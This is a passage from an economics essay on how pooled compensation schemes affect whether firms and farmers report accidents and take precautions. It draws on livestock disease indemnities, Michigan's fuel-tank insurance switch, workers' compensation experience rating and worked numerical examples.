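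When the penalty for hiding is 60, there is no share of the damage at which the invented firm would both report and buy the precaution. It reports only if its share is 10% or less, and a firm that reports buys the precaution only if its share is at least 60%. With a penalty of about 127, a firm with a 60% share would do both. Under full liability, the penalty would have to be 180. Sharing part of the bill can therefore lower the penalty needed to make firms report without giving up prevention, but the share that does this is far larger than the 5% in the twenty-firm pool, or the roughly 1% that the owner of a single reactor bears in the industry layer.

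### Firms that cannot pay

This analysis assumes that a firm can pay whatever it owes. Under full liability with a penalty of 180, a firm would have to pay 400 if investigators traced its accident: 200 in damage, 20 in other costs and the penalty. A firm with assets of 150 cannot lose more than 150, so hiding costs it at most 0.3 × 150, or 45, on average, and it will not pay 120 to report, however large the penalty.

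A pool can get this firm to report an accident by leaving it to pay no more than 45, a quarter of the damage. But the pool cannot also get the firm to buy the precaution, because an accident then costs the firm at most 45 on average, whether it reports or hides it. The precaution would therefore save the firm at most 2.25, which is less than its cost of 4.

Even without a pool, full liability does less to encourage care when firms can't pay for all the harm they might cause. This is called the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's model of strict liability, firms with very few assets take no care, and care increases as assets grow. A negligence rule works better because a firm that takes proper care avoids liability entirely, which gives it a stronger reason to take that care. Shavell (2005) adds that people whose assets fall short of the harm they might do also take part in dangerous activities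 too often.

Trout cites studies of environmental liability that find a strong judgment-proof effect. But he also notes the economist Beard's theoretical argument that poor firms may sometimes spend more on care than expected, because some of the money they spend would otherwise have gone to their victims.

Requiring such a firm to join a pool or buy insurance can make it even less careful if the price does not depend on its care. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of coverage for its nuclear plant. It might then skip inspections and training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk. But the premium would make the utility pay for the expected harm in advance, so it would be less likely to build a plant that was not worth the danger.

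A pool with flat contributions and no retention would have much the same effects. Better detection would encourage firms both to report accidents and to take care. If investigators traced a little over half of hidden accidents, the threat of losing 150 would make the invented firm report and buy the precaution while bearing 60% of the damage. If they traced fewer, firms would need a reason other than the compensation bill to take care, and Shavell suggests safety regulation and, in serious cases, the threat of prison.

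## Two tests: culled livestock and leaking fuel tanks

Large oil spills and reactor accidents are too rare, and too hard to hide, to show whether pooled compensation makes anyone report sooner. Sick animals and leaking petrol tanks are better tests because they are much more common, the owner is often the first to know, and researchers have counted reports before and after the terms of compensation changed. But a drop in reports can mean either that there were fewer incidents or that more owners kept quiet.

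### How Australia pays for an outbreak

Australia's livestock industries help governments compensate farmers for slaughtered animals under the 2002 Emergency Animal Disease Response Agreement. Its members are the federal government, the eight state and territory governments, 14 industry bodies and Animal Health Australia, which manages the agreement. One aim listed in Animal Health Australia's *Government and Livestock Industry Cost Sharing Deed* (2026) is that nobody should be "made better or worse off as a result of reporting" a disease.

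An outbreak goes through four stages:

1. A farmer or vet who suspects a serious disease tells the state authorities. The industry bodies have undertaken to ask their members to do this within 24 hours. The state then has 24 hours to notify a national committee of technical experts.
2. The state's chief veterinary officer draws up a response plan. A group of senior officials and industry presidents must approve it by consensus, and their approval starts the cost sharing.
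3. The state orders the slaughter and pays the owner what the animals would have fetched at the farm gate on the day the owner reported. If prices have risen by the time the farm can restock, the owner can claim a top-up.
4. The members divide the costs, which include extra staff and laboratory tests as well as compensation.

The split depends on who gains most from stopping the disease. The examples in the table come from Animal Health Australia's *EADRA Frequently Asked Questions* (2016).

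| Category | Main threat | Example | Governments pay | Industry pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human health or wildlife | Rabies | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | The national economy | Foot-and-mouth disease | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | Trade and farm output, on a smaller scale | African swine fever | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | Mainly the industry's own output | Equine influenza | 20% | 80% |

If a response to foot-and-mouth disease cost A$500 million, the federal government would pay A$200 million, the states and territories another A$200 million, and the affected industries A$100 million, split among them according to the value of what they produce. The federal government can advance the industries' share, which they then have up to about ten years to repay, with interest at the rate of inflation. Once costs look likely to pass 1% of the affected industries' annual output, or 2% for foot-and-mouth disease, the members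 must decide whether to spend more, change the plan or stop, according to Animal Health Australia's *EADRA cost sharing*.

Twelve of the 14 industry bodies keep their levy at zero until there is an outbreak. Duck producers pay a voluntary levy in advance, and wool producers have a reserve of A$5 million. For most farmers, the contribution is therefore a retrospective premium, like the one reactor owners owe. It is also flat. The industry as a whole owes the money, so a careful farmer gets no discount.

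A farmer who reports disease late can lose money in several ways. The state may withhold compensation if the delay helped the disease to spread, according to Animal Health Australia's *Cost Shared Compensation under the Emergency Animal Disease Response Agreement (EADRA)* (2023). If animals have already died of the disease, the agreement's members share the cost of compensating the owner only if an inspector is satisfied that the deaths were reported without unreasonable delay. The farmer may also get a lower price if news of an outbreak elsewhere has pushed the market down by the day of the report.

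The state can lose money too if it misses its own 24-hour deadline, because the other members then need not reimburse it unless the management group decides that the state acted appropriately. This precaution is sensible, since a state government might also be tempted to wait.

The scheme aims to leave people who report no worse off, but it does not quite succeed. A dairy farmer gets the value of the herd but nothing for the months without milk to sell, because compensation excludes lost production, lost profit and broken contracts. These gaps discourage reporting but encourage prevention. In the model in *The impact of federal indemnification on livestock biosecurity* (Muhammad and Jones, 2008), a farmer who gets back 80% of any damage will spend a dollar on prevention only if it avoids at least five dollars of damage. Uncompensated losses raise this spending again, and can raise it above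 the level that farmers would choose with no compensation at all.

The Australian rules show how a pool can encourage early reports, but they don't show whether it works, because the agreement covers the whole country and leaves no similar farmers outside it for comparison.

### What happened when sick sheep were worth more

The United States has a more useful record because its government changed how much it paid for infected sheep several times. Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats whose symptoms take months or years to appear. A farmer who suspected that a ewe was infected could send her to slaughter without reporting it. Between 1952 and 1992, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) offered to buy infected sheep instead. It paid $75 for a registered animal at first and $90 from 1976. From 1979, it paid two-thirds of the appraised value, up to $300.

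Kuchler and Hamm (2000), in *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs*, compared the number of confirmed cases each year with the ratio of the previous year's maximum payment to the market price of lambs. They used the lamb price as a rough measure of a ewe's value to the farmer. When the ratio rose by 1%, confirmed cases rose by 1.75% within a year and by 3.39% after about two years. A 10% rise would therefore mean about 18% more cases within a year and 38% more after about two years.

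In some years the government slaughtered the whole flock when it confirmed a case, which should have discouraged farmers from reporting. Even in those years, a 1% rise in the payment brought 1.55% more cases in the first year. The difference between those years and the others is only borderline statistically significant, so the study provides little evidence about how much the threat to the flock mattered.

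More confirmed cases could mean that farmers were looking harder, or that they were taking less care and more sheep were falling ill. Kuchler and Hamm think farmers could not have bred sick sheep for the money, because even scientists did not know how scrapie spread. That is a good argument against deliberate fraud, but it doesn't rule out ordinary carelessness, such as buying sheep without asking where they came from.

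The events of 1993 are stronger evidence of a change in reporting. USDA offered farmers one last payment that year, and confirmed cases rose to more than double the number in the years just before and after. Scrapie develops so slowly that most of those sheep must have been infected before the offer. Some farmers may have had another motive, because USDA also started a voluntary scheme that year to certify healthy flocks, which gave farmers who wanted to join a reason to get rid of infected animals.

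This supports step 3 of the argument for candour, that people admit more when they lose less by doing so. But the scrapie payments also gave farmers a positive reason to report, because a confirmed case could earn them money for a sick ewe that was unlikely to live long. Tanker and reactor owners get nothing from the pool for coming forward. The scrapie money also came from taxpayers, so the study measures the effect of payment, not of pooling.

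Kuchler and Hamm conclude that a fall in reports shows a disease is declining only if farmers still have as much reason to report it. If the payment has also dropped, the disease may be just as common as before, a problem that matters well beyond sheep.

### Paying twice for bird flu

Generous payment does harm if farmers respond by taking less care, and bird flu has made this a practical concern in the United States. About 50 million birds died or were slaughtered in the outbreak of 2014–15, and USDA then began to attach conditions to payment. From 2016, owners of large poultry farms had to certify that they had a biosecurity plan. From 2018, auditors checked the plans, but mostly by reviewing paperwork rather than inspecting farms.

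The next outbreak began in February 2022 and was much bigger. By the end of 2024, USDA had paid farmers more than $1 billion for birds and eggs. Over $200 million of that went to farms infected more than once. More than 60 commercial sites had been infected at least twice, some of them three times or more.

In December 2024 USDA tightened the rule. A commercial farm that has had bird flu must now pass an inspection of its actual biosecurity before it restocks, or it gets no payment if the virus returns. Farms near an infected site must also pass before they bring in new birds. Two months later the department announced a plan worth up to $1 billion, about half of it for biosecurity, and offered to pay up to 75% of the cost of fixing the most serious weaknesses. At about the same time it raised the payment for a laying hen from about $7 to about $17.

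A higher payment works fairly well with a stricter condition, because the payment makes reporting less painful and the inspection is meant to replace the fear of loss as a reason to prevent infection. USDA also generally refuses to pay for birds that die before officials have confirmed the infection and counted the flock. At $17 a bird, a farmer who loses 50,000 hens while waiting to call gives up $850,000. Bird flu kills chickens within days, so the rule gives farmers a strong reason to report quickly, and officials don't have to prove that a farmer hid anything. Australia's rule for animals that have already died, by contrast, requires a judgement about whether a delay was unreasonable.

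It is much harder to tell whether the conditions have made farms safer. USDA said in early 2025 that only one of about 150 farms that had followed its advice in a pilot programme later caught the virus, but farmers who volunteer for inspections and act on the advice were probably more careful than average already. Outbreaks returned in the autumn of 2025 and killed millions more birds. The department attributes most infections to wild birds, whose numbers and routes change from year to year, so the number of outbreaks in a single season is weak evidence of whether the rule works. A farm beside a lake used by migrating ducks may also catch the disease twice through bad luck.

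Surveys of pig farmers offer some indirect support for conditional payment. Tonsor's *Impact of Indemnity Expectations on Producer Biosecurity Effort* reports answers from 138 US producers in 2017. If a serious disease struck their farm, 38% expected the government to pay everyone affected, 32% expected it to pay only those who could document their biosecurity, and 30% expected no payment. The producers then chose between hypothetical biosecurity measures with different costs and benefits. When a measure came with an extra dollar towards its cost and a further one-point cut in the risk of an outbreak, the projected share who would invest rose by about 11 percentage points among those who expected conditional payment and about 7 points among those who expected unconditional payment.

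The producers chose their own expectations, though, and a farmer who already keeps good records may be more likely to assume that records will matter. A 2022 survey by Baye, Zia and colleagues, *Biosecurity indemnification and attitudes of United States swine producers*, has a similar weakness because it asked farmers about their attitudes and intentions, not what they had done. They conclude that more farmers would adopt biosecurity if payment depended on it. They also found that people who had been in the business longer were less likely to say they would report an outbreak, while those who got more of their income from the farm were more willing.

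A condition on compensation works only if the government is willing to refuse payment to a farmer who has just lost a flock. Experience with fuel tanks suggests that officials find it hard to refuse.

### Michigan closes its fund

Petrol stations keep their fuel in underground tanks. Older tanks were mostly bare steel, which rusts, and a neglected leak can spread into drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak. They could buy insurance with at least $1 million of cover or join a state fund that offered similar protection.

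Many states set up such funds because small stations complained that insurance was expensive or impossible to find. The funds paid for clean-up and for damage to neighbours. An owner typically paid a fee of about $100 per tank per year, whatever its condition, and motorists covered most of the rest through a tax of about one cent a gallon. Almost every owner joined. In principle owners had to meet technical standards, but the funds often paid those who did not. An EPA official explained that refusing to pay would leave the pollution in the ground, and that paying for clean-ups was "a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice".

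By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan needed about $234 million to rescue its fund, but the public opposed a higher tax, so in 1994 the legislature decided to close the fund to new claims. From 1 July 1995 every tank owner in Michigan had to have private insurance.

In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used this split to test whether risk-rated insurance prevents leaks. Private insurers charged far more for dangerous tanks. One large insurer charged $1,850 a year to cover a single-walled tank more than 35 years old and $185 for a new double-walled one. It also raised the premium by 10% to 20% after a leak, a mild form of experience rating. In 1997 a station could insure three modern fibreglass tanks for $825 to $1,350 a year. For three bare steel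 tanks from 1975, two insurers charged $3,800 and $5,610, and a third refused cover.

The study covers about 236,000 tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana from 1990 to 2003. Indiana also kept its state fund. The researchers counted every leak or spill that owners reported or officials discovered, then calculated the yearly share of stations and other tank sites that had at least one. They left out 1995, when Michigan changed systems midyear.

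| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 (61%) |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 (46%) |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 (49%) |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules forced owners to replace or upgrade old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did. This extra fall is 23% of Michigan's starting rate, hence the headline finding that the switch cut leaks by more than 20%. Across about 26,000 sites, it amounts to some 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs.

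Those totals depend on what would have happened without the switch. Yin and colleagues in effect assume that Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as the rate in Illinois. But Michigan started with a higher rate and so had further to fall. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as in Illinois, it would have reached 3.50 instead of 2.56. The switch would then have prevented about 245 leaks a year, or nearly 2,000 over eight years, and saved about $245 million. That would still be a 27% reduction in leaks, consistent with the "more than 20%" estimate, but the savings would be well below $400 million.

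### Why leaks fell further in Michigan

Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, so the cost of insurance did not drive more stations out of business in Michigan. Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from two other sources, in roughly equal parts.

Among stations that stayed open throughout, the leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The Michigan stations cut their number of tanks by 16%, while the number barely changed in Illinois and Indiana. The number of tanks more than 20 years old per station stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois and 15% in Indiana.

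Replacing old tanks made financial sense once premiums depended on their age. An owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums by installing new ones. Yin and colleagues estimate that replacing the tanks a year earlier would cost about $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner faced the same cost but saved nothing on the fund's fee.

The other half of the improvement came from stations that eventually closed. About as many stations closed in Michigan as in neighbouring states, but in Michigan the ones most likely to leak closed sooner. This also fits the insurance explanation, because the owners of the worst tanks faced the highest premiums.

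The evidence on maintenance is weaker. Nobody had collected records of how often owners tested their tanks or installed rust protection, so the researchers inferred from the leak figures that owners took more care.

### Fewer leaks, or only fewer reports?

A Michigan owner who had a leak after 1995 could no longer claim on the fund, so some of the drop in reported leaks might be due to owners not reporting them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but give three reasons to doubt it.

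First, they think officials would probably have found a hidden leak. Michigan inspected 30% to 40% of its sites each year, about the same as Illinois. Regulators also required a leak test whenever an owner removed or replaced a tank, and buyers normally tested the soil before taking over a station.

Second, owners who hid a leak risked losing a lot of money. Federal law allowed a fine of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak within 24 hours. If an owner concealed a leak, the insurer could cancel their cover, leaving them to pay for the whole clean-up. A polluted site was also very hard to sell.

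Third, reporting an insured leak cost the owner fairly little. Under both private insurance and the state funds, the owner lost some business during the clean-up and had to replace the tank. The main extra costs under private insurance were a higher premium and perhaps a larger deductible. Minimum deductibles were typically $5,000 or $10,000. EPA officials told the researchers that they had no evidence of a difference in reporting between the two systems.

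On paper, the fine is large enough to deter owners from hiding leaks. An owner who hid one for a year could owe about $4 million, so even a 1% chance of paying it would cost $40,000 on average, several times the deductible. In their summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers describe the fine as applying to each tank, which would make it larger. But $11,000 a day is the maximum, and they do not report how often regulators imposed the fine or how much owners actually paid. They also note that many stations are small businesses and that a serious clean-up can cost more than the station is worth. Such an owner is judgment-proof, so a $4 million fine is no more of a deterrent than a smaller one that would take the whole business.

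The third reason is the weakest because it depends on the insurer paying. Pollution insurance commonly excludes contamination that began before the policy did. An owner who discovered an old leak in 1997 might have faced the entire bill, whereas in 1995 the fund would have paid most of it. Such owners had the most to gain from not reporting a leak, and Michigan had more old tanks than its neighbours.

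The closing of the fund may have distorted the figures in another way. Owners knew in advance that it would stop taking claims, much as sheep farmers knew in 1993 that they had one last chance to be paid. Some owners may have hurried to find and report old leaks while the fund would still pay. That would have raised Michigan's count before the switch and lowered it afterwards, even if nobody broke the law. It could explain part of the change but not all of it, because Michigan had a higher rate than Illinois in every year up to 1995, not just in the last two.

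The study's figures allow a check on whether owners hid leaks. If Michigan's owners had begun to conceal them, the compulsory tests at closing stations should have uncovered many, and the leak rate at those stations should have risen faster than in Illinois. Among stations that closed by 2004, Michigan's rate was 1.7 times Illinois's before the switch and 1.8 times afterwards. Relative to Indiana's rate, Michigan's fell. The test is crude because the set of stations still open changed from year to year, but it gives no sign of widespread hiding.

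The check does not cover the stations that stayed open, which account for about half of the extra improvement. The soil there may not have been tested unless the owner replaced a tank or sold the site. Yin and colleagues admit they cannot completely rule out concealment at these stations, but they argue, plausibly, that long-established businesses on profitable sites had too much to lose by hiding leaks. Old contamination would probably have been found when the stations later changed hands or closed, so records from after 2003 could show whether Michigan had more of it than Illinois.

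Most of the fall was probably real, because the counts of old tanks do not depend on anyone admitting a leak, and they changed as one would expect from the premiums. The size of the effect is much less certain, since even modest underreporting would reduce it. Nine other states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, and Yin and colleagues say that repeating the study in those states would best support their finding.

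This is fairly strong evidence that a flat contribution to a pooled fund leads to more accidents, an objection that could not be tested with the oil and nuclear records. It is a poor test of the claim that pooling encourages candour, because both systems covered most of the cost of an ordinary new leak. Michigan changed what owners paid in advance much more than what they paid when they reported a leak.

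That difference may explain why the switch could reduce leaks without leading many owners to hide them. Insurers based premiums mainly on a tank's age and construction, which they could check without relying on the owner's honesty. A very old single-walled tank cost ten times as much to insure as a new double-walled one, while reporting a leak added at most a fifth to the premium. If insurers had charged mainly for past leaks, owners would have had a much stronger reason to hide the next one.

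### New Zealand drops the fault test

A rise in claims, like a fall in reports, can be misleading. Until July 2005, New Zealand's public accident scheme paid for an injury caused by medical treatment only if the patient could show that a health professional had been negligent or that the injury was a rare and severe complication. Patients now have to show only that treatment caused the injury and that it was not a necessary part or an ordinary consequence of the treatment. Claims rose several-fold over the next decade, to more than 10,000 a year. Some doctors may have become more open once a claim no longer meant an accusation, but the change also made many more injuries eligible, so claims would have risen even if every doctor had behaved as before. A health professional has to file the claim, but this is often the patient's family doctor rather than the surgeon who caused the injury. To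 find out whether surgeons became more candid, researchers would need to know how many injuries surgeons disclosed before the patient or another doctor noticed.

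## Conditions that protect both reporting and care

Michigan's tank insurers could base premiums mainly on things an inspector can check. A pool that cannot observe how careful its members are may charge them for their accidents instead. Because the pool usually learns of an accident from the member that had it, charges that rise with reported incidents restore the motive to hide accidents as well as the motive to prevent them.

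In the earlier example, the pooled firm bears 5% of its damage and faces a penalty of 60 for hiding an accident. It reports, because reporting costs 25 and hiding costs 27. Now suppose the pool adds a surcharge of 3 for any member known to have had an accident. A firm that hides pays the surcharge only if investigators trace the accident, so reporting now costs 28 and hiding costs 27.9, and the firm hides. The surcharge is also too small to make the firm careful. Even if the firm kept reporting, it would buy the precaution only if the surcharge were at least 55.

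The table compares this kind of charge with the other tools.

| Tool | Effect on care | Effect on reporting | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Encourages it, up to the amount the member keeps | Discourages it | Fuel-tank insurers, through deductibles |
| Contribution rated by measured risk | Encourages whatever the fund measures | Little, if the measure does not rely on reports | Michigan's tank insurers; Canadian injury insurers that reward safety audits |
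| Experience rating | Encourages it | Discourages it | Injury insurers in North America and Finland |
| Cover that depends on prompt notice | Little direct effect | Encourages it | USDA, for bird flu; Australia's livestock scheme |
| Recourse for gross negligence | Discourages the worst carelessness | Discourages it among careless members | The oil funds, within narrow limits |
| Recourse for concealment | Little direct effect | Encourages it | US oil-spill law has a similar rule, which removes the owner's cap |
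| Penalty for hiding | Little direct effect | Encourages it, if the member can pay | US fuel-tank regulators |

A retention gives a member little reason to limit the damage. Once the loss exceeds the retention, the member pays nothing more, so it saves no money by raising the alarm early. With a retention of 65, the firm in the example pays 65 whether the damage is 100 or 200, and only a penalty of about 198 would make it report. If it bore 65% of the damage instead, a penalty of about 133 would be enough.

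### Premiums that follow the injury record

The best evidence on experience rating comes from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work regardless of fault. Employers fund it, and many insurers use experience rating, charging more to employers with a bad claims record. The extra charge can exceed the cost of the injury. Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012), in *Experience Rating Workers’ Compensation Insurance*, give the example of a $3,700 claim that adds $12,000 to an employer's premiums. An employer who paid that worker's costs directly instead of filing a claim would save $8,300.

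Death rates are a good test of whether experience-rated premiums make workplaces safer, because an employer can hardly hide a death. Bruce and Atkins (1993), in *Efficiency Effects of Premium-Setting Regimes under Workers' Compensation*, studied death rates in Ontario's forestry and construction industries when the province moved from flat premiums to experience rating. They report strong support for their prediction that employers would put more resources into safety.

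*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study from California's rating bureau, followed 14,757 employers whose claims record had just moved them from a discount to a surcharge. The bureau runs the system, so it has some interest in the result. The employers' premium adjustment rose by an average of 34 percentage points. Compared with the claims of 226,177 other rated employers, their claims then fell by an extra 3% in the first year and 8% by the third.

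Employers usually get a surcharge after an unusually bad year, and their claims would have dropped back anyway. Zhang and colleagues therefore left that year out of the comparison, but a longer bad patch could still explain part of the fall, and so could employers hiding injuries. However, claims for injuries that kept people off work, which are harder to hide, fell by an extra 11% by the third year. If employers had mainly been hiding injuries, minor claims should have fallen most.

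The effect on small employers is less clear. Neuhauser and colleagues estimated that extending experience rating to more small firms in California would cut injuries by 8% to 16%, which they consider a real gain in safety. In the rating bureau's study, the smallest third of rated employers barely responded to a surcharge. The bureau also found a 17% drop in claims when employers first became subject to experience rating, but the drop was not statistically significant.

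### Injuries that go missing

Claims data from Finnish farmers can help distinguish injury prevention from under-reporting. The farmers are self-employed, so no boss can press them not to claim. From July 1997, their compulsory injury insurance gave them 10% off the premium for each year without a claim, up to 50%. Rautiainen, Ledolter and colleagues (2005) analysed 132,134 claims from 1990 to 2003 in *Effects of Premium Discount on Workers’ Compensation Claims in Agriculture in Finland*. They reasoned that better safety should reduce injuries of every severity, while under-reporting should mostly affect claims for minor injuries.

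Claims fell by 10.2% overall, which would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-sided test. Claims for injuries with no days of disability fell by 16.3%, and those for injuries with 7 to 13 days fell by 19.5%. Claims for injuries with 30 days or more did not change significantly. This pattern looks like under-reporting, although a farmer lost only about €50 to €100 in discounts per claim, less than the insurance paid for time off work. Rautiainen and colleagues conclude that farmers were probably hiding some injuries and preventing others. Minor and severe farm injuries may also have different causes, since only the minor ones peaked in summer.

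In Ontario, injuries seem to have moved from one claim category to another. Tompa (2012) found that employers whose premiums depended more heavily on their own claims record had fewer lost-time claims but more claims without lost time, and about the same number in total. According to HR Reporter's *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?*, Tompa thought the shift suggested less severe injuries and less time off. It could also mean that employers were recording the same injuries differently or bringing people back to work sooner. Tompa found no drop in permanent impairment claims, which makes it harder to attribute the shift to prevention.

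A later analysis of 21,558 Ontario firms by Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013) found fewer claims after the province strengthened experience rating in 2004, but it also raised the possibility that firms were concentrating on managing claims and costs. Employers can do that and improve safety at the same time. Thomason and Pozzebon (2002) examined about 450 Quebec firms in *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices*. They found that experience-rated employers did more than other employers to prevent injuries, and also more to challenge claims and hurry injured workers through rehabilitation.

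The Institute for Work & Health (2021) tried to measure outright suppression in British Columbia by surveying 699 people who had been injured or made ill by their work. Of these, 3.7% had lost at least two days of work and not filed a claim because they feared trouble or their employer had pressed them not to. A broader measure, which counts anyone whose employer asked them not to report lost time or threatened them over it, gives 13.0%. Suppression occurs even though, according to the labour council VDLC (2023), provincial law bans it and requires employers to report every injury that needs medical treatment.

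Bonuses for accident-free workplaces may worsen claim suppression. Among employers that workers described as suppressing claims, 40.7% offered such bonuses, compared with 6.4% of other employers. But the survey did not compare experience-rated employers with employers on flat premiums, so it cannot show that experience rating causes suppression. Most people who did not claim had other reasons, such as not knowing that they could.

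The studies suggest that experience rating prevents some injuries but also leads to some minor ones going unreported. That trade-off may be acceptable for an insurer that covers injuries like sprained backs, but it is a bad one for a fund meant to cover catastrophes, because the small accidents and near misses that are easiest to hide could also alert others to hazards. Asia Business Daily reported that a speaker at a Korean safety conference in November 2025 urged regulators to aim for zero serious accidents instead of zero accidents, so that minor ones would come to light.

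### What a fund can charge for

A charge won't discourage reporting if it is based on something the fund would find out without the member's help. Scale is the easiest to check. A charge per reactor or per tonne of oil makes members pay for doing more of something dangerous, but gives them no reason to do it more carefully. Charging based on equipment works better where the equipment is the source of the danger, as the Michigan study found with old tanks.

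Audits can cover how people work as well as what they work with. In most of Canada, employers who pass a voluntary safety audit can earn a Certificate of Recognition and a lower premium. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) compared 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 similar uncertified ones. The rate of injuries causing lost time fell 14% more at the certified firms. The rate of disabling injuries, which in Alberta also counts people moved to lighter duties, fell only 3% more. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from keeping injured people at work. The certified firms had also volunteered, so they may have cared more about safety to begin with.

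Ontario gives employers a rebate for completing specific safety measures from a list. Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, followed 1,680 participating firms and found that lost-time injuries other than COVID-19 fell 9% to 11% more than at matched firms. When they included COVID-19 claims, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Manufacturers improved most, while construction firms showed no clear benefit.

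An audit can also reward candour directly. In British Columbia's construction industry, firms that scored at least 96% on the audit had lower injury rates than those that just passed with 80%, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019). How well a firm investigated and reported incidents was among the parts of the audit most closely linked to injury rates. A fund could give a discount for a reporting system that works, however many reports it produces. The danger is that members learn only to satisfy the auditor. Critics of private insurers, cited by Trout, describe such box-checking, and even insurers who encouraged customers to hide information.

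Charging for deaths and other disasters is also fairly safe, because they are hard to conceal. Since 2008 Ontario has had a policy of cancelling an employer's rebate after a workplace death. *Putting fault back into a no-fault system*, a column in The Safety Mag, attacked this policy as a return to blame. But disasters are too rare to show whether a member is careful or just lucky. If a fund must charge for lesser incidents, it can at least charge much less for those the member reported than for those someone else discovered.

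### Paying the victims first

A fund can cover members only if they report incidents promptly, so that a member who hides an incident loses its protection. But if the fund then refuses to pay, the victims suffer for the member's failure to report.

The solution is to separate two promises that ordinary liability insurance combines, one to pay victims and one to spare members most of the bill. The fund pays every victim who proves their losses, but if a member hid the incident, it recovers the money from that member. British motor insurance works similarly. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, an insurer cannot refuse to compensate an injured third party because the driver broke a policy condition after the crash, but the policy can require the driver to repay the insurer.

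This moves the risk of non-payment from the victims to the pool. If the fund pays out 200 and the member has only 120, the other members lose 80. The oil funds have had trouble recovering money from shipowners without assets, so a new fund would benefit from requiring a bond or insurance in advance.

If a member loses all its cover as soon as it misses the reporting deadline, it has no reason to report the next day. A retention that rises with each day of delay would preserve some incentive to report. USDA's rule against paying for birds that have already died has much the same effect, because the payment shrinks as more birds die. The reporting period should start when a member first has good reason to suspect an incident, and an early report that turns out to be a false alarm should cost it nothing.

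Recourse for gross negligence is harder to reconcile with candid reporting. It gives members a reason to avoid the worst carelessness, but a grossly negligent member that reports an accident may give the fund evidence for a claim against that member. The fund would also have to prove fault, which would bring back some of the litigation it was meant to avoid. Recourse for concealment creates neither problem for a member that reports honestly, however careless it was. A fund that wants early warnings should probably reserve full recovery for concealment and leave gross negligence to regulators, or recover only a limited amount from a careless member that reported promptly.

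### Combining the tools

Suppose a pool uses a retention, a notice condition and a penalty together. The member pays the first 65 of any loss. If the member hides an accident and investigators trace the accident to it, it loses its cover, repays the fund for all the damage and pays a fine of 70. As before, the damage is 100 after a prompt report and 200 after a delay, the other costs of admission are 20, and the chance of tracing is 0.3.

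- **Reporting** costs 65 + 20 = 85.
- **Hiding** costs 0.3 × (200 + 20 + 70) = 87.
- **The precaution** saves 5% of 85, or 4.25 a year, and costs 4.

The member reports its accidents and buys the precaution. The yearly cost to society is 9; under full liability, it was this low only with a penalty of 180. These calculations omit the member's one-twentieth share of the pool's payments, which would add 1.75 to the cost of reporting but not change the result.

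The scheme works because a member that hides an accident returns to full liability. Hiding costs 87 with or without the pool, and the pool only lowers the cost of reporting, from 120 to 85. This is close to what Kaplow and Shavell recommend.

The margin is thin, though, and a small drop in the chance of tracing is enough to undo the result.

| Chance of tracing | Cost of hiding | Does it report? | What the precaution saves the member | Does it buy? | Yearly cost to society |
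|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 87.0 | yes | 4.25 | yes | 9 |
| 0.28 | 81.2 | no | 4.06 | yes | 14 |
| 0.20 | 58.0 | no | 2.90 | no | 20 |

At 0.2, the member hides its accidents and skips the precaution, which is the worst outcome in the example. Full liability with the same fine would be no better, because the member would still hide its accidents.

Raising the fine to 205 would restore both reporting and care, but a member whose accident was traced would then have to pay 425, which many firms could not afford. Even at 0.3, the original scheme works only on members with assets of at least 283, nearly three times the damage from a promptly reported accident.

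Making accidents easier to trace may be more practical. Yin and colleagues note that all underground fuel tanks in the United States have been required to have some form of leak detection since 1993. Independent monitoring of this kind makes it riskier to hide a leak without discouraging owners from reporting one.

The fund could also lower the retention to 38. Reporting would then cost the member 58, and the member would report even if the chance of tracing were only 0.2. But it would no longer buy the precaution, so the yearly cost to society would be 10. The original scheme costs society 9 a year if the chance of tracing is 0.3, and 20 if it is 0.2. A fund will seldom know the true chance of tracing, because nobody can count the accidents that were never traced, so with these numbers the lower retention is the safer choice.

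## When the one who must give warning is a government

Oil spills provide little evidence of how governments behave when they have something damaging to admit. The state that reports a spill is usually the one whose coast is polluted, and the 1992 Fund pays its claims along with everyone else's. The flag state, where the owner registered the tanker, pays nothing. Even Spain, which had to defend its decision to order the damaged *Prestige* away from its coast, was mainly a claimant.

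A government may be the first to learn of a reactor accident, and some of the victims may live in other countries. The closest thing to a compensation pool for that case is the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, adopted in 1997 and in force since 2015.

### A small fund with twelve members

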